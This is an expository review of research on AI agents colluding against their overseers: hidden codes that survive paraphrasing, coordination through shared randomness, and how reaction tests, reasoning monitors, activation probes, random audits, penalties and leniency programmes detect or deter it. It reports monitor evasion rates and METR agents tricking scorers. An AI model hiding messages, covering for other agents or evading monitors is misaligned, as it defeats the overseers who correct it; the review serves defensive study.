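If honest reviewers actually write "No concerns" 60% of the time while A still uses it half the time, ε is about 0.02 and the limit is 0.6. One report is therefore weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates. In 100 reports, an honest reviewer would write "No concerns" about 60 times and A about 50 times, a difference of two standard deviations. Keeping long records helps an overseer detect an imperfect code like this one, but not a code whose messages have exactly the same distribution as honest reports.

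Language models make close imitation practical, because software can read the probability of each word a model might write next. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models set up secure codes themselves, using coding tools and shared resources.

The secure schemes that Denamganaï reviews all need something that only the two parties share, such as a key. A company can make these schemes harder to use by making sure it can read any memory its agents share, and by recording everything that two agents both see. These measures aren't a complete defence. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Nicholas Hopper showed that two parties can agree on a key through innocent-looking messages even if they start with no shared secret. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an observer with realistic computing power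 can't tell that they are doing so.

### What paraphrasing removes

The company can have another model rewrite every message before it arrives, to try to destroy any hidden code without having to find it. An ideal paraphraser's output depends only on the message's meaning. "No concerns" and "Looks fine" mean the same thing here, so the paraphraser treats them alike and B learns nothing from A's choice between them.

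However, the paraphraser has to preserve the meaning so that the agents can do their work, and A can hide its code in the meaning instead. Suppose a program has four equally minor faults and an honest reviewer would mention one of them at random. A can send two bits by choosing which fault to mention, and the paraphrased report will still name that fault. In general, the hidden information that survives paraphrasing is at most the entropy of the meaning, which is how uncertain the meaning is to someone who already knows the context. Denamganaï credits Motwani and others with proving in 2024 that paraphrasing cannot remove information carried by the choice of meaning.

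The company can reduce the hidden signals that survive by giving its agents less choice. If reviewers have to list every fault in the order they appear in the program, an honest reviewer has almost nothing left to choose. A could then signal only by omitting or inventing faults, which the company could discover by checking the work.

Some hidden information can survive real paraphrasers. Denamganaï cites a 2023 study by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt in which paraphrasing limited the researchers' own codes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. In a 2025 study by Mathew and others, recipients still decoded one-bit messages correctly more than 90% of the time when the sender had optimised its code against paraphrasing. A kilobyte is about 170 words, so an ordinary review could carry the one bit the reviewers need.

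Imperfect paraphrasing may still damage a scheme. If A and B each misread 10% of the other's reports, exactly one of them sees a false mismatch in 18% of periods, while both see one in only 1%. An agent that sees a mismatch doesn't know whether its partner saw one too, which is the problem the reports were supposed to solve.

### Coordination without messages

Agents can coordinate without sending anything if they both see something that the company doesn't.

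Suppose two reviewers can each neglect one of two modules in each period, and the company can inspect one. A fault gets through only if both reviewers neglect the same module and the company inspects the other. If they always neglect the first module, the company will learn to inspect it every time. If each chooses at random, they neglect the same module half the time, and the company inspects the other module in half of those periods, so faults get through in a quarter of all periods. If the reviewers choose independently, they can't guarantee themselves more than that.

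Now suppose both agents can see which of two automatic tests finished first, a random detail that the company doesn't record. They neglect the first module if the first test finished before the second, and the second module otherwise. Their choices always match, but the company still has to guess which module they are neglecting, so faults get through in half of all periods.

On its own, each reviewer's record looks like a series of coin tosses. The company would discover the pattern by comparing the two records, but it still couldn't predict the next choice without seeing the tests.

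Olivier Gossner and Tristan Tomala analysed secret correlation of this kind in 2007 for a team that plays a repeated game against an opponent with poorer information. The team has to create its own secrets. A member can act at random in a way that its partners observe better than the opponent does, and the team can later use the result as shared randomness. Acting at random often lowers the team's current payoff, so the team has to balance that loss against the value of having secrets later.

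Gossner and Tomala measure these secrets in bits of entropy. In the long run, the team cannot use more secret randomness than it creates, and this limit determines the best payoff it can guarantee. If the reviewers in the example receive a new secret coin only every other period, they can still get faults through in three periods out of eight.

Two agents can also use anything that they both see and the company doesn't as the key to a hidden code. The company therefore has a reason to record whatever two or more of its agents can observe, even details that are irrelevant to the work, such as the order in which tests finish.

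### Testing how a partner reacts

A hidden instruction is useful only if somebody acts on it, so Denamganaï tests the recipient instead of the message. The overseer takes a logged prompt in which a suspected partner received a message, rewords the message without changing its meaning, and reruns the model to see whether its action changes. The overseer then repeats the test on an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. If the wording carries a code, rewording the message should change the partner's action but not the outsider's.

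The overseer measures the change by running each version several times and comparing how often the agent takes each action. The change is 0 if the frequencies are the same and 1 if the versions have no actions in common. After a correction for random variation, the score is the partner's change minus the outsider's.

Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. In some markets, two sellers had a joint bonus and a code. The second seller was to keep its price if the first seller's message began with S and lower it if the message began with L. A script wrote the first seller's messages so that the initial letter was unrelated to their meaning. For comparison, another language model read all the sellers' messages and judged whether the market contained collusion. There were ten markets of each type.

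| Market | Reaction score | Markets flagged by the message reader |
|---|---|---|
| No instructed collusion | −0.015 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.012 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, openly stated intention | −0.100 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus and code | 0.590 | 6 of 10 |
| Code and stated intention | 0.480 when they agree, 0.525 when they conflict | 9 of 10 |

The reaction test separates the markets with a code from those without one. The message reader fails to do so, and flags fewer markets when there is a code than when sellers were not told to collude. Its flags in the latter markets may not all be false alarms, because the sellers there were openly discussing price floors. When the message reader saw only the first seller's messages, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets.

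The test can't detect a code that lies in the choice of meaning, because the rewritten message still contains it. It also can't detect sellers that keep prices high without communicating because they share a bonus. If a code came from the model's training, the outsider would know it too, and the difference would shrink. Denamganaï gave the agents their code and assumed that they didn't expect a test, so it is unclear how well the method would work against a code that agents developed themselves.

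The test might work well on the two reviewers. They stop covering when their reports differ, so destroying the code in A's report would often create a false mismatch and change B's next action. The company could detect this change even if neither reviewer had ever punished the other. But if B waited for several mismatches before reacting, editing a single message would not change what B does.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

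Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found no clear link between how faithful a model's reasoning is and how much it colludes, so a company might not be able to rely on faithful reasoning to reveal a scheme.

Lee and Park had nine language models set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two sellers, and had eight of them do the same in markets with three. The sellers saw one another's previous prices. Lee and Park measured collusion by the profit gain, which is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are the highest the sellers could jointly achieve. To measure how faithful a model's reasoning was, they compared the influences it described with those that statistical tests found in its behaviour.

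With two sellers, GPT-5 had the most faithful reasoning of the nine models, scoring 0.94 out of 1, and a profit gain of 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the second-lowest faithfulness score, 0.68, and a profit gain of 0.98. With three sellers, GPT-5's profit gain fell to 0.27 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell to 0.36, but GPT-5 remained the most faithful model. Across the nine models, the correlation between faithfulness and collusion with two sellers was −0.30, which could easily be due to chance.

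Faithful reasoning may not reveal collusion because it may contain nothing incriminating. A model might truthfully write that its rival charges 1.80, that undercutting could start a price war, and that it will therefore charge 1.80 too. This is ordinary business reasoning, but sellers can also use it to keep prices high without an agreement.

Lee and Park conclude that monitoring written reasoning can't be a standalone safeguard. They compared scores for faithfulness and collusion but didn't test a monitor that looks for collusion in the text, so their evidence doesn't show that such monitoring is useless. When the collusive Claude models stated a cooperative intention, they also priced cooperatively, so a reader could have recognised the coordination from their reasoning alone.

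Agents in METR's transcripts also revealed their intent in their reasoning, often writing explicitly that they wanted to trick the scorer. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in disguising their thoughts. Reading the reasoning seems most useful when agents know they are breaking a rule. If the two reviewers began covering for each other without thinking of it as a scheme, their reasoning might resemble that of Lee and Park's sellers.

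### Reading internal states

An overseer with access to a model's internals can also use a probe, a simple classifier that looks for patterns in the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes. Rose and colleagues run a probe on every agent in a group and combine the scores.

Combining the agents' individual scores is difficult because the overseer doesn't know how many agents collude, or which. Ten agents can form 1,013 different groups of two or more. Using the highest score works well if a few agents stand out, while an average works better if many agents each look slightly suspicious. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best in every case, and none of those they tried performed best on every task.

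The probes were trained on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, then tested on a blackjack game in which colluding agents secretly signalled what they knew about the cards. For each of four models, the best method reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Monitors that read only the transcripts could not tell colluding games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of the signalling. One such monitor, Claude Sonnet, caught only 11 of 20 colluding games even after seeing examples from the probes' training data.

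A probe can score this high without detecting a decision to collude. In tests like these, only the colluding agents are told to collude, so a probe can do well by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, checked this by adding agents that receive the instruction and refuse it. In their main task, groups of three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and the one the colluders want.

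A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell colluders from refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A rebuilt version of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. When Mohsin and Rahman included refusers in a probe's training, it separated the two groups perfectly. But when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.61. Part of this drop may come from giving the probe unfamiliar input. In a second task, where agents review program code, the AUROC fell less, to 0.75.

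The timing of a test can also inflate a detector's score. After the vote, flagging any group in which someone voted for the colluders' option gives an AUROC of 0.990, but this rule can't be used before the vote. It also does worse in code review, because honest reviewers sometimes approve flawed changes too. There it catches only 15% of attempts when false alarms are limited to 1% of honest groups. A company has the same problem with its two reviewers, since an approval looks suspicious only to someone who knows the work was poor.

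Comparisons between probes and text monitors can mislead as well. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier from the option each agent publicly supported in each round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. The probe trained on refusers caught 86%, but largely because it could detect the secret instruction, which never appeared in the public discussion.

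To test whether a probe can detect the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices could still tell colluders from refusers after the researchers removed the instruction, with an AUROC of 0.73. The best version caught 45% of attempts before the vote, again at a 1% false alarm rate. More training examples didn't help. The probe made its worst errors on agents that coordinated in private for honest reasons.

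Agents might also learn to collude through training, without being instructed to. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents. The probe trained on instructed colluders and refusers separated these agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but at its usual threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest runs. The probe trained on free choices flagged no honest runs, but it caught only 14% of the runs with a collusive goal.

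The evidence is weakest for schemes that agents develop by themselves. Rose and colleagues found that their probes transferred only partly to these schemes. In one environment, agents mentioned their coordination in 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so someone reading the transcripts would have found almost nothing. On different cases, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance, while a classifier based on word counts reached an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed their collusion openly. A company that doesn't know which kind of scheme to expect therefore has reason to use both probes and text monitoring.

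Agents can also try to avoid detection. Mohsin and Rahman's instruction-trained probe caught 87% of collusion attempts, but only 71% when they told the agents about the monitor and 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Mohsin and Rahman did not test agents trained to fool a probe. A company that rents a closed model usually can't see its internal states, so it would depend on the model's developer to run the probe.

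An alarm from the probe trained on free choices is 45 times as likely when agents are trying to collude as when they aren't. The ratio for the two reviewers' team score was only 4. But if one group in a thousand colludes, only about 4% of the probe's alarms will be genuine. A second alarm from an independent test of the same accuracy would raise this to about two thirds. Running the same probe again would add much less, because whatever caused one false alarm would probably cause another. The company would do better to follow an alarm with a reaction test or an inspection of the work.

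## Random audits by the principal

Inspecting the work takes time and money, so the company can do it in only some periods. The agents' choices depend on *h*, the probability that an audit uncovers their scheme in any given period. If the company audits one period in five and an audit uncovers the scheme half the time, *h* is 0.1.

### How an audit weakens the scheme

A successful audit ends the scheme and may also impose a penalty, *F*, on each agent. Because the agents reach another period of covering only if the audit misses them, their effective discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − *h*).

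Suppose each reviewer sees everything the other does and δ is 0.95. They can then keep covering for each other as long as the effective discount factor is at least one third. If audits only end the scheme, the company would have to catch the agents in roughly two periods out of three (*h* of about 0.65) to break it.

A penalty makes much rarer audits sufficient. Let *V* be the total value of the scheme to one agent. In each period the agent gets 1 and expects to lose *hF*, and the scheme survives with probability 1 − *h*, so

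*V* = (1 − *hF*)/(1 − δ(1 − *h*)).

With *h* at 0.1 and no penalty, *V* is about 6.9, compared with 20 without audits. The scheme still survives easily, because an agent gains only 0.5 by refusing to cover.

How large *F* has to be depends on how the company treats an agent that refuses to cover in the period when the audit succeeds. If the company punishes it like its partner, the agent gains 0.5 by refusing but loses its future payoff from the scheme, δ(1 − *h*)*V*, which is less than 0.5 once *F* exceeds about 9.2. If the company spares it, the agent compares *V* with the 1.5 it gets by refusing, and the scheme breaks once *F* exceeds about 7.8.

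| Chance of discovery, *h* | *F* needed if the defector is punished too | *F* needed if the defector is spared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48 | 45 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

The company loses nothing by sparing the defector, because that reviewer reported honestly. To do so, the company only needs an audit that establishes what each reviewer did.

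If the agents could commit to the scheme, it would remain profitable at an *h* of 0.1 until *F* reached 10. Because they can't, it breaks down at a lower *F*.

These numbers hold only if a discovered scheme never restarts. In Cahyono's experiment, pairs often went back to accepting unverified work even after one or both members had been replaced. If the reviewers resume covering in the next period, they lose only the penalty when they are discovered, so audits without a penalty would not deter them, and *F* has to exceed about 9.3 instead of 7.8.

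### What a penalty can be for an AI agent

A penalty of 7.8 is worth nearly eight periods of covering. Courts can fine a firm that much, but it is less clear what an AI agent has to lose. Idowu and colleagues suggest lowering its reward or reputation score, taking away abilities such as shared memory or certain tools, or excluding it from some or all work.

Exclusion hurts an agent only if it gains from honest work. In the running example, honest work has a payoff of 0, so an excluded agent loses only the scheme. If an honest job were worth *w* more per period to the agent than having no job, the agent would lose 19*w* from permanent exclusion. When *h* is 0.1, *w* would then have to be above 0.41 to deter covering.

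Penalties during training, by contrast, change how an agent behaves later, whether or not it expected them. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation by Chica and others in which Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing platforms. The algorithms learned to collude, but much less when penalized for pricing above the market average, and collusion almost disappeared when the penalty was large. That penalty applied to prices anyone could see. If a penalty depended on discovering a hidden scheme, the algorithm would incur it far less often and might also learn to hide better.

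After training, a penalty deters only an agent that expects it and cares about it. The agents METR studied believed that an automated check would disqualify cheats, and they cheated anyway. Idowu and colleagues add that a developer can copy or slightly alter a punished model and release it with a clean record. They also point out that it is hard to tell whether agents coordinated on purpose or by accident. Wrongful penalties weaken deterrence too, because an agent that expects punishment either way has less reason to be honest. If a company cannot find a penalty its agents respond to, it can only end the scheme, so the *h* of 0.65 applies.

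### Surprise visits and announced dates

Suppose the company audits every tenth period and the agents know when. If each audit looks only at that period's reviews, the agents report honestly in the tenth period and cover for each other in the other nine. They lose a tenth of their gains and are never penalized, however large the penalty. Random audits at the same average frequency would stop the scheme once the penalty *F* exceeded 7.8, provided they found every cover-up in the periods they checked.

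Announced audits become the better choice if the company keeps complete logs and each audit covers all ten periods. The agents can't clean up beforehand, and the announced date is close to a known end for the scheme. They therefore have too little reason to cover for each other just before the audit, which removes their reason to do so in the period before that, and so on back to the start. With δ at 0.95, this happens even without a penalty if each audit has more than about a 94% chance of uncovering the scheme and ending it permanently. Random audits at the same average rate would not stop the scheme. But announced audits work this well only if the agents reason backwards from the date, and if an audit misses the scheme one time in ten, the agents can expect enough future benefit to keep it going.

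*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) works out when a regulator should inspect a single firm. The firm's quality changes over time and depends on its effort. An inspection makes the current quality public, and the firm earns more when the public thinks well of it. Effort benefits the firm only if quality is still high at the next inspection, so under a fixed schedule the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection. If the regulator shortens the interval enough to motivate the firm even then, it inspects more often than it needs to the rest of the time. If it inspects at a constant random rate instead, the expected wait for the next inspection is always the same, so the firm's incentive doesn't drop after an inspection.

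Random audits can require far fewer inspections than a fixed schedule. Suppose that waiting for an inspection reduces the value of effort by about 10% per period, and that the firm exerts effort only if at least half of that value remains. A fixed schedule then needs an inspection every 6.9 periods, while random inspections can be ten periods apart on average.

Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are better when the regulator mainly wants information, because random inspections sometimes come close together, when little can have changed. If both purposes matter, the best policy may be to leave a firm alone for a set time after each inspection, inspect it with some probability when that time is up, and after that inspect at a constant random rate.

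A company with a small audit budget must choose between checking every agent a little and checking some agents a lot. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used speed checks as a metaphor for school exams and argued that incentives should be concentrated on those who find it hard to comply. For pupils who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover. Varas and colleagues summarise his conclusion as saying that monitoring should be predictable when it is very expensive and random otherwise.

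*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives an example with 100 citizens. Half of them would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random from all 100, nobody is certain to be caught and there are 50 crimes. If they announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, half of the population, only the potential criminals with blue eyes offend, and there are 25 crimes.

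The same reasoning applies to a company with many pairs of reviewers. Suppose the penalty *F* is 4 and the company spares defectors. If it only has the capacity for an *h* of 0.1 across all pairs, it deters none of them, because *F* would have to be 7.8 (see the table). If it raises *h* to 0.2 for half of the pairs, tells them so and ignores the rest, it deters that half. The company can choose the half arbitrarily, but the selected agents have to know they were chosen before they act. They also must not be able to move their cover-ups elsewhere, just as citizens can't change the colour of their eyes.

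Eeckhout and colleagues applied their model to Belgian police, who announced in advance where and when they would use radar. The data covered 6.5 million cars in one province between 2000 and 2003. They combined the estimated deterrent effect with figures for the value of a life and concluded that the benefit of a little more enforcement was close to its cost.

Drivers who can choose their route are harder to deter in this way. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with the police in Rajasthan, India, run mostly in 2011. Police stations were randomly assigned to set up drunk-driving checkpoints always at the best spot in their area, to rotate them among their three best spots, or to run no extra checks. The checks reduced nighttime accidents by about 17% and deaths in those accidents by about 25%, but almost all of the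 benefit came from the rotating checkpoints.

The police caught fewer drunk drivers at the fixed checkpoints as the weeks went by. The number did not fall at the rotating checkpoints, which suggests that drivers had been avoiding the fixed ones rather than staying sober. Agents would probably evade announced audits in a similar way if they could shift poor work from an audited project to an unaudited one. Announced audits therefore suit a company that can check a team's whole record or confine some agents to audited work. Otherwise, the company should make its audits unpredictable.

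### What the agents learn from an audit

If the agents can see the audit results, they may be able to use them to monitor each other even after the company has removed their own means of doing so, as in Sugaya and Wolitzky's folk theorem for random auditing.

Suppose the reviewers see nothing about each other's reviews, not even a team score. The company rechecks a few reviews and posts the results, but treats a missed fault as an honest mistake and lets the pair carry on. If A refuses to cover for B and the company happens to recheck that review, B learns that A reported the fault and permanently stops covering for A. With δ at 0.95, A then loses 19. Rechecking and publishing one review in 38 is therefore enough to sustain covering.

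If the company rechecks 10% of reviews, fines a reviewer for each missed fault, and publishes the results, the scheme survives until the fine reaches about 4.8. If the company keeps the results secret, neither agent finds out that its partner refused to take part, and the scheme fails even without a fine.

Publication does no such harm when every audit that finds a cover-up also ends the scheme. If the audit reaches A's review, the company stops the scheme if A covered, and B stops it if A refused, so A has nothing extra to lose by refusing. The danger comes from audits that show what each reviewer did but are too weak or too lenient to break up the pair.

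Delaying results is a poor substitute for keeping them secret here. With 10% of reviews rechecked and no fines, the company would have to hold results back for at least 14 periods before refusing to collude became worthwhile. The Danish concrete makers also seem to have coordinated using delayed figures.

It is also hard to keep results secret. If the company sends poor work back to its author as soon as a reviewer flags it, the author knows that the reviewer refused to collude. The company could instead have another agent repair the work, or return it much later along with other corrections. A penalty can also reveal a result, for example if an agent suddenly loses access to a tool.

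Varas and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about disclosure. In their model, the regulator should always publish what it finds, because withholding it would weaken the firm's incentive to maintain quality. But their model has only one firm, which cares about its reputation and has no partner that could use the results to enforce a scheme.

If the company keeps its audits completely secret, agents may assume there are none. It can announce how often it audits and what the penalty is without revealing any particular result. To show that the audits are real, it can publish totals for hundreds of pairs, from which a reviewer can learn almost nothing about its own partner.

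### Paying agents to report each other

Agents in a scheme already know what an audit is meant to find, so the company could reward them for revealing it. Competition authorities do this through leniency programmes, which cancel or reduce the fine of a cartel member that confesses. In the European truck cartel, according to Idowu and colleagues, MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros, while the other members paid 2.93 billion euros between them. Full immunity usually goes only to the first member to confess, so each member has reason to worry that another will confess first.

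Suppose one of the two reviewers can refuse to cover, report the scheme, escape the penalty and collect a reward *R*. The scheme breaks if 1.5 + *R* is more than *V*. Without audits, *V* is 20, so the reward would have to exceed 18.5. With *h* at 0.1 and a penalty of 5, *V* falls to about 3.4, and a reward of 2 is enough. Without a reward, the penalty would have to reach 7.8. Rewards and audits reinforce each other because audits lower what an agent expects from the scheme, which reduces the reward needed to break it.

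Leniency can also help a scheme survive. Suppose δ is only 0.2, too low to sustain covering even when the agents see everything. B threatens to report A's poor work to the company if A ever refuses to cover. This threat is credible only because leniency spares B the penalty, which B would otherwise pay too. Refusing gains A 1.5 now but brings a penalty of *F* in the next period, for a discounted total of 1.5 − 0.2*F*. The scheme is worth 1.25 to A, so A keeps covering if *F* is at least 1.25.

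B's threat fails if A can claim leniency first, so the company should accept a confession submitted with an honest review and protect the agent that confesses. Paolo Buccirossi and Giancarlo Spagnolo showed in 2006 that a badly designed leniency programme can even make one-off illegal deals possible, such as a bribe paid to an auditor, because each side can threaten to report a partner that doesn't deliver. Without that threat, neither side could trust the other.

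Laboratory experiments have found both effects. Jeroen Hinloopen and Adriaan Soetevent reported in 2008 that fewer cartels formed under a leniency programme, and that those that did were less likely to survive. In a 2012 experiment by Maria Bigoni, Sven-Olof Fridolfsson, Chloé Le Coq and Giancarlo Spagnolo, fines without leniency also led to fewer cartels, but the remaining ones charged higher prices. Subjects reported partners who had undercut them, even though they had to pay a fine themselves. Adding leniency deterred more cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Subjects reported cartels systematically only when they were rewarded for doing so, and prices then fell.

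These subjects were people, some of whom were willing to pay to punish a traitor. Idowu and colleagues propose similar programmes for AI agents, with larger benefits for earlier confessions, and dedicated whistleblower agents that earn rewards for exposing schemes. Neither proposal has been tested. A reward also has to be something the agent values, which raises the same difficulty as the penalty.

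A potential reporter may also fear retaliation. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) study an agent that threatens to retaliate against the likely informant whenever the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes after every report and never otherwise, everyone knows after an intervention that somebody reported, and the threat can silence everyone. The principal therefore has to ignore some reports and sometimes intervene without one. For example, if it investigates half of the pairs it receives a report about and a random 10% of the rest, a report raises the chance of an investigation, and so of retaliation, by 40 percentage points, compared with 100 if it investigated only after reports and after every one.

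The drawback of blurring is that the company doesn't respond to half of the reports. But Chassang and Padró i Miquel point out that a stronger response to reports improves incentives only as long as the threat doesn't change what the informant is willing to report. Random audits are useful even when they find little, because they give an informant an innocent explanation for the investigation.

The company could also ask agents to report themselves. In *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), a principal achieves the highest possible compliance by inspecting at fixed intervals and suspending inspections while the agent admits that it isn't complying. Like Varas and colleagues, Wagner and Knoepfle study a single agent, so their result doesn't show that fixed inspection dates would work against two agents that cover for each other.

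### Auditors who can be bought

So far, we have assumed that the auditor is honest. If the company uses a third agent to audit the reviewers, that agent could join the scheme and report no problems in exchange for a share of the gains.

Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, look for the cheapest way to prevent such deals. Suppose a reviewer gains 1 from a cover-up and loses 2 if the auditor reports it. The company later detects a false audit report with probability 0.2 and then takes away the auditor's pay. An auditor with pay *w* expects to lose 0.2*w* by lying, and will lie for any larger bribe. If every auditor gets the same known pay, the company has to pay each one 5, so that the bribe uses up the reviewer's entire gain of 1.

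Now suppose the company secretly tosses a coin and pays the auditor either 5 or nothing. Any auditor would accept a bribe of 1, but that would use up the reviewer's whole gain. If the reviewer offers almost nothing, the auditor will refuse and report it half the time, so on average the reviewer loses as much as it gains. Neither offer makes the cover-up worthwhile, and the company pays only 2.5 on average. The best spread of pay lowers this cost to about 1.53. More generally, Ortner and Chassang show that secret random pay saves over half the cost when the penalty is at least twice the gain.

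They compare the idea to an undercover operation in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. Contractors could no longer be sure that an inspector would accept a bribe that an ordinary inspector would take.

Random pay can backfire if auditors already differ in ways the reviewer cannot see, such as how much they dislike lying. The reviewer is then already unsure how large a bribe an auditor will accept, and more variation in pay may add auditors who accept small bribes faster than it adds auditors who demand large ones. Ortner and Chassang prove that random pay still helps if, under fixed pay, the reviewer's best bribe is no more than half the penalty it avoids.

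A company that doesn't know these quantities can learn from its auditors' reports, but not from the total number, since fewer reports might mean less cheating or more bribery. If pay already varies, the company can compare auditors at different pay levels who face the same kind of reviewers. When the highest- and lowest-paid auditors report more cover-ups on average than those in the middle, a slightly wider spread of pay reduces cheating.

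This method also requires that auditors cannot prove what they earn. An AI auditor could show a reviewer its instructions, but the reviewer would have little reason to believe them because the auditor could just as easily have made them up. If both agents could read the same configuration file, the auditor's earnings would no longer be secret.

### Testing the auditor

An auditor may also be lazy rather than corrupt, and approve everything without looking. A second auditor hired to check the first could be lazy too. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, solves this problem by testing the auditor with violations that the principal has arranged.

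In Rahman's example, Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check every night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Sometimes she secretly takes money out. On those nights she pays him only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob can't know which report will get him paid unless he counts the money. Rahman notes that American airport security tests its screeners covertly in much the same way.

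The company could secretly ask an agent to plant a fault in 10% of its work. Suppose inspecting a piece of work costs the auditor 0.5, and the company pays it 6 for finding a planted fault and about 0.67 for correctly approving sound work. An auditor that approves everything earns 0.6 on average, and so does one that rejects everything. One that inspects earns 1.2, or 0.7 after the cost of inspecting, so it does better than either. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, or the auditor will learn to find only the planted ones.

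Covert coordination can defeat this method. If the worker tells the auditor about a fault that the principal asked it to plant, the auditor can collect its pay without looking at anything else. Rahman acknowledges this weakness in a 2009 version of the paper and offers a repair. The principal also pays the worker whenever the auditor approves its work, even if the work contains a requested fault. The worker then always wants the auditor to believe that the work is sound, so the auditor can't trust its tips. This works only if the two don't share their pay or repay each other later.

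### Random auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on keeping auditors honest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. So auditors presumably often skipped the measurements.

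Working with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years. The other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew how often this would happen but not where. In the second year, their pay depended on accuracy, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the more accurate half.

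The engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories that had kept the old system, to measure how honest its auditors were. Those auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of factories as over the limit for particulate air pollution, when the true share was 59%.

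Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more truthfully at the factories under the new system, so the difference came from the incentives and not from better auditors. The factories responded by polluting less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts.

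Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat measurements could have become just a larger sum to bargain over, and repeat measurements would have done less if factories could still choose a lenient auditor. A company could copy the package for its AI agents by randomly assigning an auditor to each piece of work, rewarding the auditor from a budget that the audited team can't influence, and secretly repeating a fifth of the auditor's checks. Random assignment would protect against favours between particular agents, but not against auditors that are copies of the model they audit and tend to be lenient towards every copy of it.

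## Learning algorithms under noisy, delayed or partial observation

The theory of repeated games describes equilibria, in which no agent could gain by changing its strategy. An agent that learns by trial and error repeats actions that earned it more, without calculating an equilibrium. It might therefore miss a scheme that the theory allows or settle into one that the theory rules out, and both have happened in simulations.

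Most of these simulations use Q-learning. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with one number for each combination of a situation and an action. The number estimates how much the algorithm will earn, now and later, by taking that action in that situation. After each period, the algorithm corrects the number it has just relied on:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

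The learning rate α determines how far a single experience moves the estimate. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by choosing at random, typically less often over time. If the two reviewers were Q-learners that remembered only the last team score, each would have a table of four estimates, one for covering and one for honesty after a high score, and the same two after a low score. A reviewer would have learned to punish if its estimate for honesty was higher than its estimate for covering after a low score but not after a high one.

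### Price wars without a clock

*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) places two Q-learning algorithms in a market modelled on Green and Porter's. Each algorithm secretly chooses one of 15 output levels. The price is either 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus total output. Competing sellers would produce 100 units each, and sellers in a perfect cartel would produce 75. The algorithms remember only the last price. At about a third of the possible prices, a seller cannot tell whether its rival produced more or demand was weak.

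With δ at 0.95, they ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They also ran versions with fixed demand and versions in which the algorithms saw each other's output. The table gives the average profit gain, as a percentage of the gain from full collusion.

| | Fixed demand | Random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers see each other's output | 84.2% | 79.7% |
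| Sellers see only the price | 89.6% | 76.3% |

With fixed demand, the price reveals the rival's output exactly, so monitoring is perfect in both rows. Random demand lowers the sellers' profit gain by 4.4 points if they see outputs and by 13.4 points if they see only the price. The difference of about 9 points is the effect of imperfect monitoring. When Calzolari and colleagues let demand vary between 250 and 350, the effect grew to between 17 and 18 points, but the profit gain was still 72%. Noise therefore reduces learned collusion, as the theory predicts, but these amounts are far from enough to end it. Collusion also persisted with more sellers, with a gain of 72.7% for three and 66.6% for four.

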